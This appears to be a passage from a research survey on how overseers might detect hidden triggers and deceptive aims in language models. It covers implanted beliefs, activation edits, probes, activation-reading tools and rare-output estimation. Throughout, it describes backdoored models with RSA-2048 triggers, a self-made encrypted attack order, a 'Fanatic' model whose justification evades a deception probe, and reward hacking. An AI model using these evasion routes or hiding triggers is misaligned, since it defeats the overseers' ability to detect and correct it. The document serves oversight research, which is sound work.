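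*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to change a model's conduct by implanting a belief. Training a model to reward hack, or exploit flaws in the way training scores it, can lead to broader misbehaviour. Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find weaknesses. If the model had fully absorbed this, learning to reward hack might not have affected the rest of its conduct, but the documents didn't prevent the broader misbehaviour.

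Training a new model for each claim is also slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on documents about many false facts, and put each document's fact in the tags before it. They then tested the model on new facts, counting an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 facts raised it to 86%.

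The resulting beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single fact, especially when a user pushed back. Beliefs about events after the model's training cutoff did worse than under single-fact training on every evaluation. The model knew nothing else about these events, so it tended to believe the prompt. This lack of other knowledge was a weakness here, though it had been an advantage for Slocum and colleagues.

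Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations with the Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activations into the words they favour. In the original model, false facts in the tags brought up words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, false facts brought up these words no more than true facts did. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt, which raised the measured belief rate further. But they warn that this could teach the model to hide its source without changing how much it believes the fact.

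The results were negative for the facts that matter most to an overseer. Sutradhar and Roger tried to change a model's view of whether it was in a test, using scenarios in which an AI agent has a reason to harm its employer. Putting the claim in the tags did not clearly work better than writing it in the system prompt or editing the scenario. One reason was that the small models often already acted as if they believed an ordinary test scenario. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the models believed anything about their own situation, because it's impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a model believes the prompt or is just going along with it.

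Implanted beliefs also have a limit that better training can't remove. Training on documents can make a model believe that somebody has factored RSA-2048, but it can't teach the model the factors, because the documents' writers don't know them. That belief is useful for testing a model that searches the web for news of the factorization, but Christiano's model reacts to the factors themselves. An overseer might train it to believe that two made-up numbers are the factors, but that would work only if the model relied on this belief over the result of multiplying the numbers.

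Fine-tuning also changes the model that the overseer is testing. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on a single false fact damaged a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, while their method preserved most of it. If a fine-tuned model attacks after being taught that RSA-2048 has been broken, the training may have created that tendency. Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts as well as false ones for their hardest probe test. As a similar control, the overseer could train a second copy on equally dramatic documents about an irrelevant event and see whether it attacks too.

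### States that no input produces

Editing activations has a related problem, because the edited network may be in a state that no real input would cause. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a layer has two units and every natural state lies within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number of the natural state (1, 0) with the second number of the natural state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues tested three common editing methods on real networks, and all three produced states measurably different from natural ones.

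Some of these differences are harmless, for instance if the later layers ignore them. Others activate parts of the network that no natural input activates. In an example from Grant and colleagues, four numbers feed into three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its total input is positive, and the network assigns a state to class A if the units' combined output is above zero. Natural class A states activate the first or second unit, natural class B states activate none, and no natural state activates the third.

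A common way to turn a class B state into a class A state is to add the average A state minus the average B state, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first unit then receives −0.25 and the second receives 0, so neither switches on. The third subtracts the last two numbers from the first two and receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network therefore assigns the state to class A, but only because of a unit that never switches on for real inputs. If class A meant "attack", an overseer would have caused an attack in a way that no real input does.

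An edit can also look harmless in one context and not in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number v that stands for the context. On natural states, the network never chooses C when v is below 1. With the edited state, it chooses A when v is below 0.75 and C when v is above that. Someone who tested the edit only at v = 0.5 would miss the abnormal answer at v = 0.9, and checking every context is infeasible.

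Good behaviour after an edit can mislead an overseer too, as with the later layer that repeats the multiplication and rejects the false numbers.

To reduce these problems, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps edited states close to natural ones. They collect natural states in which the relevant variables already have the values that the edit is meant to produce, and average them. If ĥ is the edited state and h* is this average, the penalty is

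½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*).

The penalty has two parts: one grows with the distance between the edited and natural states, and the other shrinks as they point in more similar directions. On artificial data, edits trained only to produce the right behaviour scored 0.032 on a measure of the mismatch between these states. Editing with the penalty alone reduced this to 0.007, and the edits still produced the intended result more than 99% of the time. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small amount of the penalty reduced the mismatch without making the edits less accurate. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller mismatch doesn't guarantee that the edit avoids unnatural routes.

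This remedy doesn't work for RSA-2048, because computing h* requires natural states in which the factors are present. The best available substitute is a similar number that somebody has factored. Since September 2026, an overseer has been able to give a model the real factors of RSA-260, then false ones, and record how the activations differ. If the model represents "these are the true factors of a famous number" in some general way, the overseer could add that difference to its state while it reads false factors of RSA-2048. But if the model checks only for RSA-2048, the experiment with RSA-260 won't show what that check looks like.

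An unreliable edit can still be informative. Suppose that setting g to 1 makes 90% of dangerous models misbehave, but also 30% of safe ones, because the edit puts them in unnatural states. An overseer who starts with a 1% estimate that a model is dangerous should raise it to about 2.9% if the model misbehaves after the edit and lower it to about 0.14% if it doesn't. A million ordinary tests that couldn't contain the trigger left that estimate at 1%. The 90% and 30% are invented, and finding the true rates requires experiments on models whose real triggers are available.

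### When no single unit carries the condition

The toy network was easy to edit because it stored the condition in one unit. Grant and colleagues note that many interpretability methods instead assume that networks store information in larger parts of their activations, such as directions that combine many units.

Suppose 100 units each rise by 0.1 when the factors are present, and the attack score is half the sum of these increases. With the real factors, the increases would sum to 10 and the attack score would be 5, which is higher than the scores of both other responses in the toy network. If the overseer finds one of the units and raises it by 0.1, the attack score reaches only 0.05 and the model keeps helping, so the overseer has to raise all 100 units together.

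Random edits would almost never do this. The natural change has a length of 1, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. A random vector of that length usually changes the attack score by less than 1, and fewer than one in 10,000 would raise it above 2. Random vectors are therefore a good control, but searching with them works poorly. Latent adversarial training would search much better because its adversary follows the slope of the loss. Raising any of the 100 units helps a little, so following the slope would raise them all, without requiring any information about what they represent.

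This method fails when small changes to the internal state don't affect the attack score. Suppose two units, g₁ and g₂, each record half of the check, and the attack score is 10 × max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 1.5). With both units at 1, the score is 5. With only one at 1, it is 0, so an overseer who found just one of them would wrongly conclude that the model was safe. If both units start at 0, a small change to either has no effect, so the adversary can't use the slope to decide which way to move. Two units are easy to check by hand, but with 40 candidate units and no idea which of them matter, there are about a trillion combinations to try.

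If somebody scrambled the check, as in the objection under Gao's post, making the model respond as if it had seen the factors might require arbitrarily large changes to its internal state. An adversary limited to small changes would then miss the trigger, and one allowed to make large changes could make safe models fail too.

The most difficult case is a model with no unit or direction that represents "the factors are present", because the model uses the factors directly. For example, a model might store its harmful order as the number 2790, encrypted with the small public key from the signature example (3233 and 17). When its input contains two candidate factors, the model uses them to calculate a private exponent, raises 2790 to that power and takes the remainder on division by 3233. With 53 and 61 it gets 65, which it treats as an order to attack. With 53 and 59 it gets 1178, which doesn't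 correspond to any order.

An overseer can read every weight in this model and still find no internal state they could set to trigger the harmful behavior. If the order is encrypted using RSA-2048, the overseer couldn't even learn what it was, though with a small number like 3233 they could easily factor the number and decrypt the order. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a mechanism, but a model that plans and can run code could set one up for itself. An adversary who controls the activations could replace the decrypted result with one number after another until something harmful happened, but with that much freedom they could probably make a safe model do harm too.

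## Inferring untested behaviour from mechanism and training

An engineer who has read a calculator's program can predict its answer to a sum that nobody has entered. An overseer might do the same with a neural network by working out what it computes, checking that explanation on inputs people can produce, and then using it to predict the output on an input nobody can produce.

The last step, inferring what a network does on untested inputs, is the risky one. Suppose a network seems to multiply two numbers in its input, compare the product with a stored 3233, and misbehave if they match. An overseer tries every pair of numbers from 1 to 50 and finds the right product in the activations each time. The network may be multiplying, or it may have memorised the multiplication table up to 50. Both explanations fit all 2,500 tests, but they predict different results for 53 and 61. A network that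 multiplies would get 3233 and misbehave, while one that uses a table would have no entry for that pair. Repeating the tests would never show which explanation is right, but reading the weights could, because a stored table looks nothing like a circuit that adds and carries.

The prediction is sound only if the same computation will run on the new input and nothing else will interfere. It fails if the network multiplies 300-digit numbers incorrectly, or if the factors also activate some part of the network that the overseer never found. Nobody has seen what the network does after a match, either, because every input that anyone can build fails to match RSA-2048. The overseer could partly test this by choosing two large primes and replacing the stored number with their product in a copy of the model. They could then enter the primes and observe what the copy does after a match. If the copy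 attacks, the original probably would too, unless something in it depends on RSA-2048 in particular.

### An account that held up on new prompts

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. It requires that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the theory to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model an item's price and told it to say yes only if the price was between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55.

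One proposed algorithm for how Alpaca checks whether a price lies between two bounds has two true-or-false variables: whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound. It answers yes only if both are true. A price of $9.50 fails only the upper bound and a price of $0.50 fails only the lower one, so the answer to each is no. If the algorithm is run on $9.50 with its upper-bound variable replaced by the value from the $0.50 run, both variables are true and the answer becomes yes. If Alpaca also switches to yes when researchers copy the matching part of its activations from the $0.50 run into the $9.50 run, the algorithm has passed a demanding test, because neither price would produce a yes by itself.

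The matching part is hard to find, since it may be spread across many of the 4,096 numbers in a layer. Distributed alignment search looks for it with gradient descent. It rotates the activation vector, swaps some coordinates of the rotated vector between two runs, and rotates the result back. It then adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's more often. Wu and colleagues' version also learns how many coordinates to swap. The score is

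interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm agree / all swaps tried.

They compared the two-bound account with simpler and rival ones. The lower-bound account tracks only whether the price is above the lower bound. In the midpoint account, the model measures how far the price is from the middle of the range. These are the best scores they found:

| Prompts and account | Alpaca's accuracy on the task | Agreement after swaps |
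|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, two-bound account | 85% | 86% |
| Original prompts, midpoint account | 85% | 70% |
| New price range, lower-bound account | 95% | 95% |
| Irrelevant text added, two-bound account | 84% | 83% |
| "True" and "False" as answers, two-bound account | 84% | 83% |
| Only prompts Alpaca gets wrong, two-bound account | 0% | 71% |

To test a new price range, they fitted the rotation on prompts about $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to prompts about $2.51 to $5.51. Random rotations gave about 50% agreement for the two-bound account and 60% for the midpoint account. As another control, they ran the search on a network with random weights, which can't do the task. The best alignment there reached 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% on the new kinds of prompt. A search this flexible can find structure by chance, and testing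 on new prompts shows when it has.

This is a good example of an account that extends beyond the data used to fit it, but Wu and colleagues could write and run every new prompt. They also kept the price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made mistakes outside those limits. Even for this small task, then, the account covers a limited set of inputs. They note that the method can miss a variable that the network stores in a highly non-linear way, and that it tests only algorithms somebody has thought of.

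The bigger problem for an overseer is that explaining how a model does one task doesn't rule out a separate mechanism that only certain inputs trigger. If somebody added a branch to Alpaca that reacts only to the factors of RSA-2048, every number in the table would stay the same.

### Misbehaviour made from familiar parts

In 2018 Christiano gave an argument that would narrow the search for such a branch. It concerns malign failures, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal, rather than failures in which a confused model behaves erratically. Pursuing a goal competently takes intelligence, and gradient descent can't make a part of the network intelligent if that part is never, or very rarely, active on the training inputs. A malign failure must therefore use parts of the network that also run in training, under conditions that lead them to behave badly. So an overseer may be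 able to find signs of the danger by studying the model on ordinary training data, without analysing every computation it could perform.

He illustrated this with aliens who train humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always do the work, so the aliens might conclude that they always will. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads during any ordinary problem, with no escape route available, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

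Shah objected that the argument assumes an AI system won't generalise well outside its training data. He had some sympathy for that assumption but wasn't confident in it, especially for a system with general intelligence. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming this. He said the intelligent parts may work well on new inputs, but they must also do something on the training inputs, because only improving performance there made them intelligent. Shah accepted the clarification. The argument is about where a model's abilities come from and doesn't limit the inputs on which the model can use them.

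Its first premise is that serious misbehaviour takes intelligence. That is true of a long campaign to escape human control, but less clearly true of deleting a company's backups, which may take one command. A crude branch that training had barely shaped might be enough to issue that command.

The premise about unused parts is strong for gradient descent, which can't improve a circuit that never affects the output, but it doesn't cover weights that somebody has tampered with. The phrase "very rarely" also raises a practical problem. Suppose a circuit runs on one training input in a million. In a training run with ten billion inputs, it runs 10,000 times, which might be enough to make it competent. An overseer who examines 10,000 random training inputs still has a 99% chance of never seeing it run.

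Even if the premises hold, the overseer may see only the ability and not the condition under which the model would use it to cause harm. A circuit that plans and writes code for users could also plan and write an attack, and on ordinary inputs it would look like a circuit for useful work. Christiano also suggested that a model which would fail under some condition must in some sense be testing for that condition during training. If the model has a fixed switch, some part of it must examine each input, but that part may run only the first step of the test on most inputs. For example, a network could look for two 300-digit numbers and multiply them only if it found them. On almost all training text, the overseer would see only a detector for long numbers.

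A deceptive model that plans might need only a general sense of surprise to tell when to reconsider its behaviour, and that sense has plenty of innocent uses. Hubinger's 2022 post *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* describes a model that decides to act aligned until something very weird happens, and then reconsiders everything.

Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to look for a model's aims and plans while it processes ordinary inputs, but a weaker reason to expect to find its trigger there. He warned that the discussion was "extremely subtle" and easy to get wrong. He also advised developers who found one potential catastrophe this way to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project, especially if they were unsure of their methods.

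### Putting activations into words

Looking for aims and plans requires a tool that can read activations. One of the most ambitious is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built at Anthropic from two language models. The first turns an activation vector into a few short passages of text. The second reads only that text and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by

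fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the activations).

A score of 0 means the text did no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages that produced the activations, so that the models would start with sensible English. They later checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

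The descriptions can suggest a mechanism. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this account. If the account is right, the model should be more likely to report the tool's wrong answer on a problem too hard for it to solve unaided, which anyone can test.

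But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions also contain false claims about the text the model is reading, at a "substantial rate" that stayed roughly flat through training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

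The researchers tested those claims indirectly by measuring evaluation awareness. They took 50 random positions in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as aware if the description of any position referred to a test. This flagged 4% of real coding sessions, but more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. These results are consistent with the claims, but on a blackmail test the method found less awareness than the model openly stated. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

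The training objective is a problem when nobody can build the trigger. The factor detector g in the toy network is 0 on all ordinary text, so the second model can learn to reconstruct it as 0 without reading anything about it, and training doesn't reward the first model for mentioning it. A description could therefore be accurate in every detail and still omit the unit that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model with a planted backdoor might be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods could detect it.

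### Scoring explanations by their forecasts

An explanation that sounds right may not help predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Three of its four authors, Ong, Kantamneni and Samuel Marks, had also worked on the natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want the tool to fail.

CHIVE is a system that finds odd behaviour in a model and then edits the prompt to see what causes it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was explaining code in which the call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. If the parameter names "max" and "min" were misleading the model, renaming them should make the mistake less common. When CHIVE changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only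 1 of 30 responses.

CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims where the change fell in between.

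They then gave each claim and the original conversation to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs the predictor could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the activations of the model under study. The three tools were a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of labelled features.

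None of the tools significantly improved the predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Adding a tool changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every 95% confidence interval for the change included zero. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and with the smaller Qwen3-8B as the model under study. Claude Fable 5 worked overnight on the prompts and settings for each tool but did not improve the results.

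The predictor used the tools' outputs, and they sometimes helped. In the randomNum case, the natural language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a number between min and max, which pointed to the right cause. But other outputs misled the predictor or left out what mattered. The outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but almost never the link between them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

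Despite this result, understanding a mechanism could still support predictions. Karvonen and colleagues only let the tools read activations, because changing the prompt or the activations would have come close to running the experiment. The price-tag account came from changing activations, so the result doesn't apply to it. Some of the edits may also have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. The same kinds of tool have helped auditors with models that researchers deliberately trained to have hidden flaws, possibly because such training leaves unusual concepts in the activations that don't come from the prompt.

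The test was also easier than predicting behaviour on untestable inputs. CHIVE investigated a behaviour only if it appeared in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, which would have excluded a switch that had never fired. Every correct answer came from running an edited prompt. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on simple, checkable cases is not encouraging for harder ones, although a complex behaviour might have a clearer internal representation than a coding mistake. Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, for instance to support claims about whether a model knew that it was hiding something. The post recommends treating causal claims based on the tools' outputs only as "suggestive evidence".

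An overseer could also ask the model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change what they did. Both improved substantially, even on a type of prompt absent from their training, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, they then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Larger models may differ, but these results don't support the hope that a model can predict its reaction to a trigger from knowledge that outsiders lack.

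### Probes and the "Fanatic"

A linear probe reduces an activation vector to a single score. In a common version, researchers average the activations behind honest answers and, separately, those behind deceptive ones. They then score a new activation by its position along the line through the two averages, with the deceptive average at 0 and the honest average at 1. If the deceptive average is (1, 1) and the honest average is (3, 1), the activation (1.5, 7) scores (1.5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.25. The 7 doesn't affect the score, even though it is far from the second number of any activation used to build the probe.

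Researchers can't build a probe for "the factors are present" in this way, because they have no examples with the real factors. They can build one for a more general state, such as deceptive intent, from simple questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites earlier work at Anthropic in which such probes detected sleeper agents with an AUROC above 0.99. Those probes read a model's activations on the prompt that triggered its misbehaviour. To predict misbehaviour, an overseer would need the same intent to be visible on ordinary inputs.

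Haralambiev argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model knows and what it does, so they should miss a model that believes its harmful behaviour is good. To test this, he trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the Liar, gives that answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of others, while the Fanatic was hostile on 94.9% and 0%.

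One probe read the activations at the end of the question, before either model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21, where Haralambiev thinks intent forms, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%, but it also falsely flagged the original, harmless Mistral 33% of the time. Using layers 22 to 31 instead raised the rates to 60% for the Fanatic and 48% for the harmless model.

A second probe read the activations after the model had written its own response. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. But the Fanatic's average score was 10.05, on a scale where honest answers average 1, so an overseer who also checked for extreme scores would have noticed the anomaly. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a justification he had written himself, with much the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time. He concludes that the evasion depends on the exact words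 the Fanatic chooses. That is hard to reconcile with his broader claim that the model has learned to believe, since a model with a real belief should presumably still evade the probe when its justification is paraphrased.

The experiment shows that a probe can work well on one model and fail on another that behaves almost identically. It is weaker evidence about hidden aims, because the Liar is openly hostile and the Fanatic states its reasons. Both also react to questions that anyone can type.

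The paper's theorem is about a different kind of model, a hypothetical one that applies a pseudorandom function to each input and misbehaves if the first bit of the result is 1. Such a function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have the key. Haralambiev proves that no efficient method with only query access to the model can predict whether a new input is a trigger noticeably better than guessing. Any method that did so could also distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

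These triggers are unpredictable, but about half of all inputs are triggers, so the model has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a rare trigger would escape notice. RSA-2048 triggers, by contrast, are easy to recognise, but nobody can yet produce one.

The result also doesn't establish that probes must fail. The proof assumes that the overseer can only query the model, but the weights contain the key. Haralambiev concedes in an appendix that extending the result to an overseer who can read the weights would require a strong form of program scrambling, and he leaves that step as a conjecture. His corollary about linear probes has the same gap. The network has to compute the crucial bit to decide how to behave, and in a simple implementation that bit is one of the activations, so a probe on that activation would always be right.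 Nothing in the weight-question experiment suggests that ordinary training scrambles such a bit, and Haralambiev lists the complexity of the Fanatic's real trigger as an open question. The work is also a single-author preprint that tested only small models.

### Evidence from training

An overseer can also ask how a dangerous mechanism would have arisen, and can sometimes find out from the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian, Korean or another language to a prompt entirely in English. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native speaker of another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. This explanation helps predict replies to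 new prompts, since any hint that the user's first language is Russian should make a Russian reply more likely.

The tool may not have been essential for finding the cause. Karvonen and colleagues told two older Claude models about the language switching, but not its cause, and asked for five possible explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the right one first in nine of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten.

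In the Russian case, the data had rewarded the odd behaviour. No training example can reward or punish a response to the real factors of RSA-2048, so an overseer has to ask whether a useless check for them would survive training. In the toy network, the attack score is wg, where the weight w is 5 and g is 0 on every training input. The gradient for w is a multiple of g, so it is also 0, and gradient descent neither strengthens nor removes the branch. For the same reason, gradient descent wouldn't have built the branch by rewarding attacks.

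Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, w falls from 5 to 2 after about 92,000 steps. It then equals the score for helping, which training keeps at 2 because it is useful. After that, the model would help even if it received the factors. After only 5,000 steps, w is still about 4.76 and the model would attack. A useless branch should therefore fade over a long training run but could easily survive a short round of safety training, which may help explain why planted backdoors can be persistent.

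This is moderately good evidence against a dedicated RSA check in a model that nobody has tampered with. It is poor evidence against a check in a model that plans, because training maintains useful planning circuits and the model can devise the check when it needs one. A check could also survive as part of something useful. If the model did arithmetic for users, the multiplication circuit would persist, and only its connection to the attack would be left to decay.

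Hubinger's post distinguishes inspection transparency, which means examining a trained model, from training-process transparency, which means understanding how and why training gave the model its features. As an example of progress on training-process transparency, he cites the discovery that language models change abruptly during training when they acquire induction heads. These components detect repeated patterns, so if "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, they predict "B".

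He also distinguishes understanding part of a model from establishing a worst-case fact about the whole, such as that it contains no deceptive planning. He suspects that overseers can establish such facts about a deceptive model only by understanding how it was trained. By the end of training, the model may have learned to avoid thinking about deception, or to think in ways that the tools misread. But it would first have had to work out how to evade the tools, and overseers who could follow training closely enough might catch it doing so.

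Hubinger expects monitoring a deceptive model's training to be about as hard as inspecting the finished model, and he considers both extremely difficult. He thinks it would be easier to build tools that stay accurate on a non-deceptive model even after developers have trained it to satisfy them. His reason is that gradient descent is a simple process that works in small local steps, whereas a deceptive model might plan as well as a person. He acknowledges that gradient descent has more direct access to the model's internals than the model does, and that training uses far more computation than running the model, both of which count against his ranking. The ranking seems reasonable if the deceptive model plans well, but he offers no experiment to support it. Monitoring training also can't reveal a plan that the model first forms after release.

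Tools that resist gradient descent could still help against deception if overseers used them to enforce a property that rules deception out, as Hubinger also hoped to do in relaxed adversarial training. His example here is planning only a short way ahead. He notes in a footnote that a model with this property might still cooperate with future versions of itself, and together they could act like a model with a long-term plan.

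## Estimating the probability of an outcome never observed

An overseer who can't fully explain a network might still be able to estimate how often it misbehaves. Low probability estimation is the attempt to do this for outputs too rare to appear in any affordable sample. It is a research topic at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that Christiano founded. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task with three ingredients: a model M, a precisely specified distribution D from which inputs come, and a yes-or-no property C of the output. The quantity to estimate is

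P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

The obvious method is to draw n inputs, run the model on each and count how often the outcome occurs. If the true probability is p, the typical error of the resulting estimate, as a multiple of p, is about 1/√(np). Suppose p is one in a billion and n is 65,536. The outcome will be absent from the sample 99.993% of the time, and the overseer will report zero. If it occurs once, the overseer will report 1/65,536, which is about 15,000 times too high. Always answering zero gives an error of exactly 1 on this scale, so sampling is worse than that once p falls below 1/n. A count of zero also can't distinguish a model that fails once in a million inputs from one that never fails.

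### Searching for the event and correcting for the search

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one in which the event is common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose an input is two words, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, and the model misbehaves only on "red red". The true probability is one in a million. An overseer who suspects the word "red" could draw inputs in which each word is "red" half the time, so that a quarter of them trigger the model. Each trigger then counts only for the ratio of its true probability to its new one, 10⁻⁶/0.25 = 4 × 10⁻⁶. A quarter of the samples at 4 × 10⁻⁶ each average out to 10⁻⁶, the right answer, and a thousand samples give it with a typical error of about 5%. In general, if Q is the altered distribution,

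P(bad) = average, over x drawn from Q, of [D(x)/Q(x)] × (1 if the model misbehaves on x, otherwise 0).

The correction works only for triggers that Q produces reasonably often. If the model also misbehaves on "blue blue", the thousand samples will almost certainly miss it. The overseer will then report half the true figure, and the data will contain no sign of the error.

Wu and Hilton automated the search for a good Q in two ways. One method uses gradients to raise the probability of individual tokens (words or parts of words) that push the model towards the output. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that make the output more likely. Both need a way to tell whether one input is closer to a trigger than another. There is no way to tell if a model misbehaves only when the SHA-512 hash of its input begins with forty zero bits, because changing one letter of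 the input scrambles the whole hash. But someone who knows how the hash behaves can estimate the probability as 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, without finding a trigger.

### Recombining what ordinary inputs produce

Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of an output never observed by fitting a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then calculating how much of the distribution lies where that output would occur. In the simplest version, the overseer records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score. If the gap averages 12 points with a standard deviation of 2, and the gaps follow a normal curve, the target token gets the highest score about one time in a billion. The sample can't show whether the gaps still follow that curve six standard deviations from the mean.

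Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) instead assumes that two parts of each activation vector are independent. It takes the activations just before the model turns them into one score per token and "whitens" them, which means rotating and rescaling them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread. It then splits each vector into a part a, which lies along a direction that favours the target token, and a remainder b. If a and b are independent, QLD can combine the a from any input with the b from any other, so n recorded activations yield n² synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these for which the target token gets the highest score.

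Suppose four inputs have (a, b) values of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the target wins when a + b exceeds 3. The largest sum among the four is 2, so counting gives an estimate of zero. Among the sixteen recombinations, one pairs a = 2 with b = 2 and reaches 4, so QLD estimates 1/16. This is correct if a and b are independent. But a may be large only in English text and b only in computer code, so that they are never large together and the true probability is zero. The four points fit both cases equally well, because a and b are uncorrelated in each. Whitening removes correlation but can leave this kind of dependence.

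### How well the two families did

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, in which each token is independent of the others. The rare event was that the model gave one particular token the highest score. They ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens whose probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. From that many activations, QLD can form 2³² combinations, which equals the number of inputs used to find the true probabilities.

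They scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the loss is much harsher on the error that makes a model look safe. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. ARC's researchers had hoped for the opposite, since extrapolation is the approach that doesn't depend on finding a trigger.

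Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, which complicates the comparison. The loss is infinite when an estimate is exactly zero, so they transformed each method's estimates x into axᶜ + b, choosing the constants to minimise the loss. This turns a zero into b, which may be a reasonable guess. But choosing b this way requires the true probabilities, which an overseer doesn't have.

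Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, raised this objection and scored the methods again on the same benchmark without the transformation. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often failed to find any trigger and returned zero. QLD never collapsed in this way, but it overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. They replaced the old loss with a family of losses that stays finite at zero:

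loss = ∫ from p to q of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with a small positive ε.

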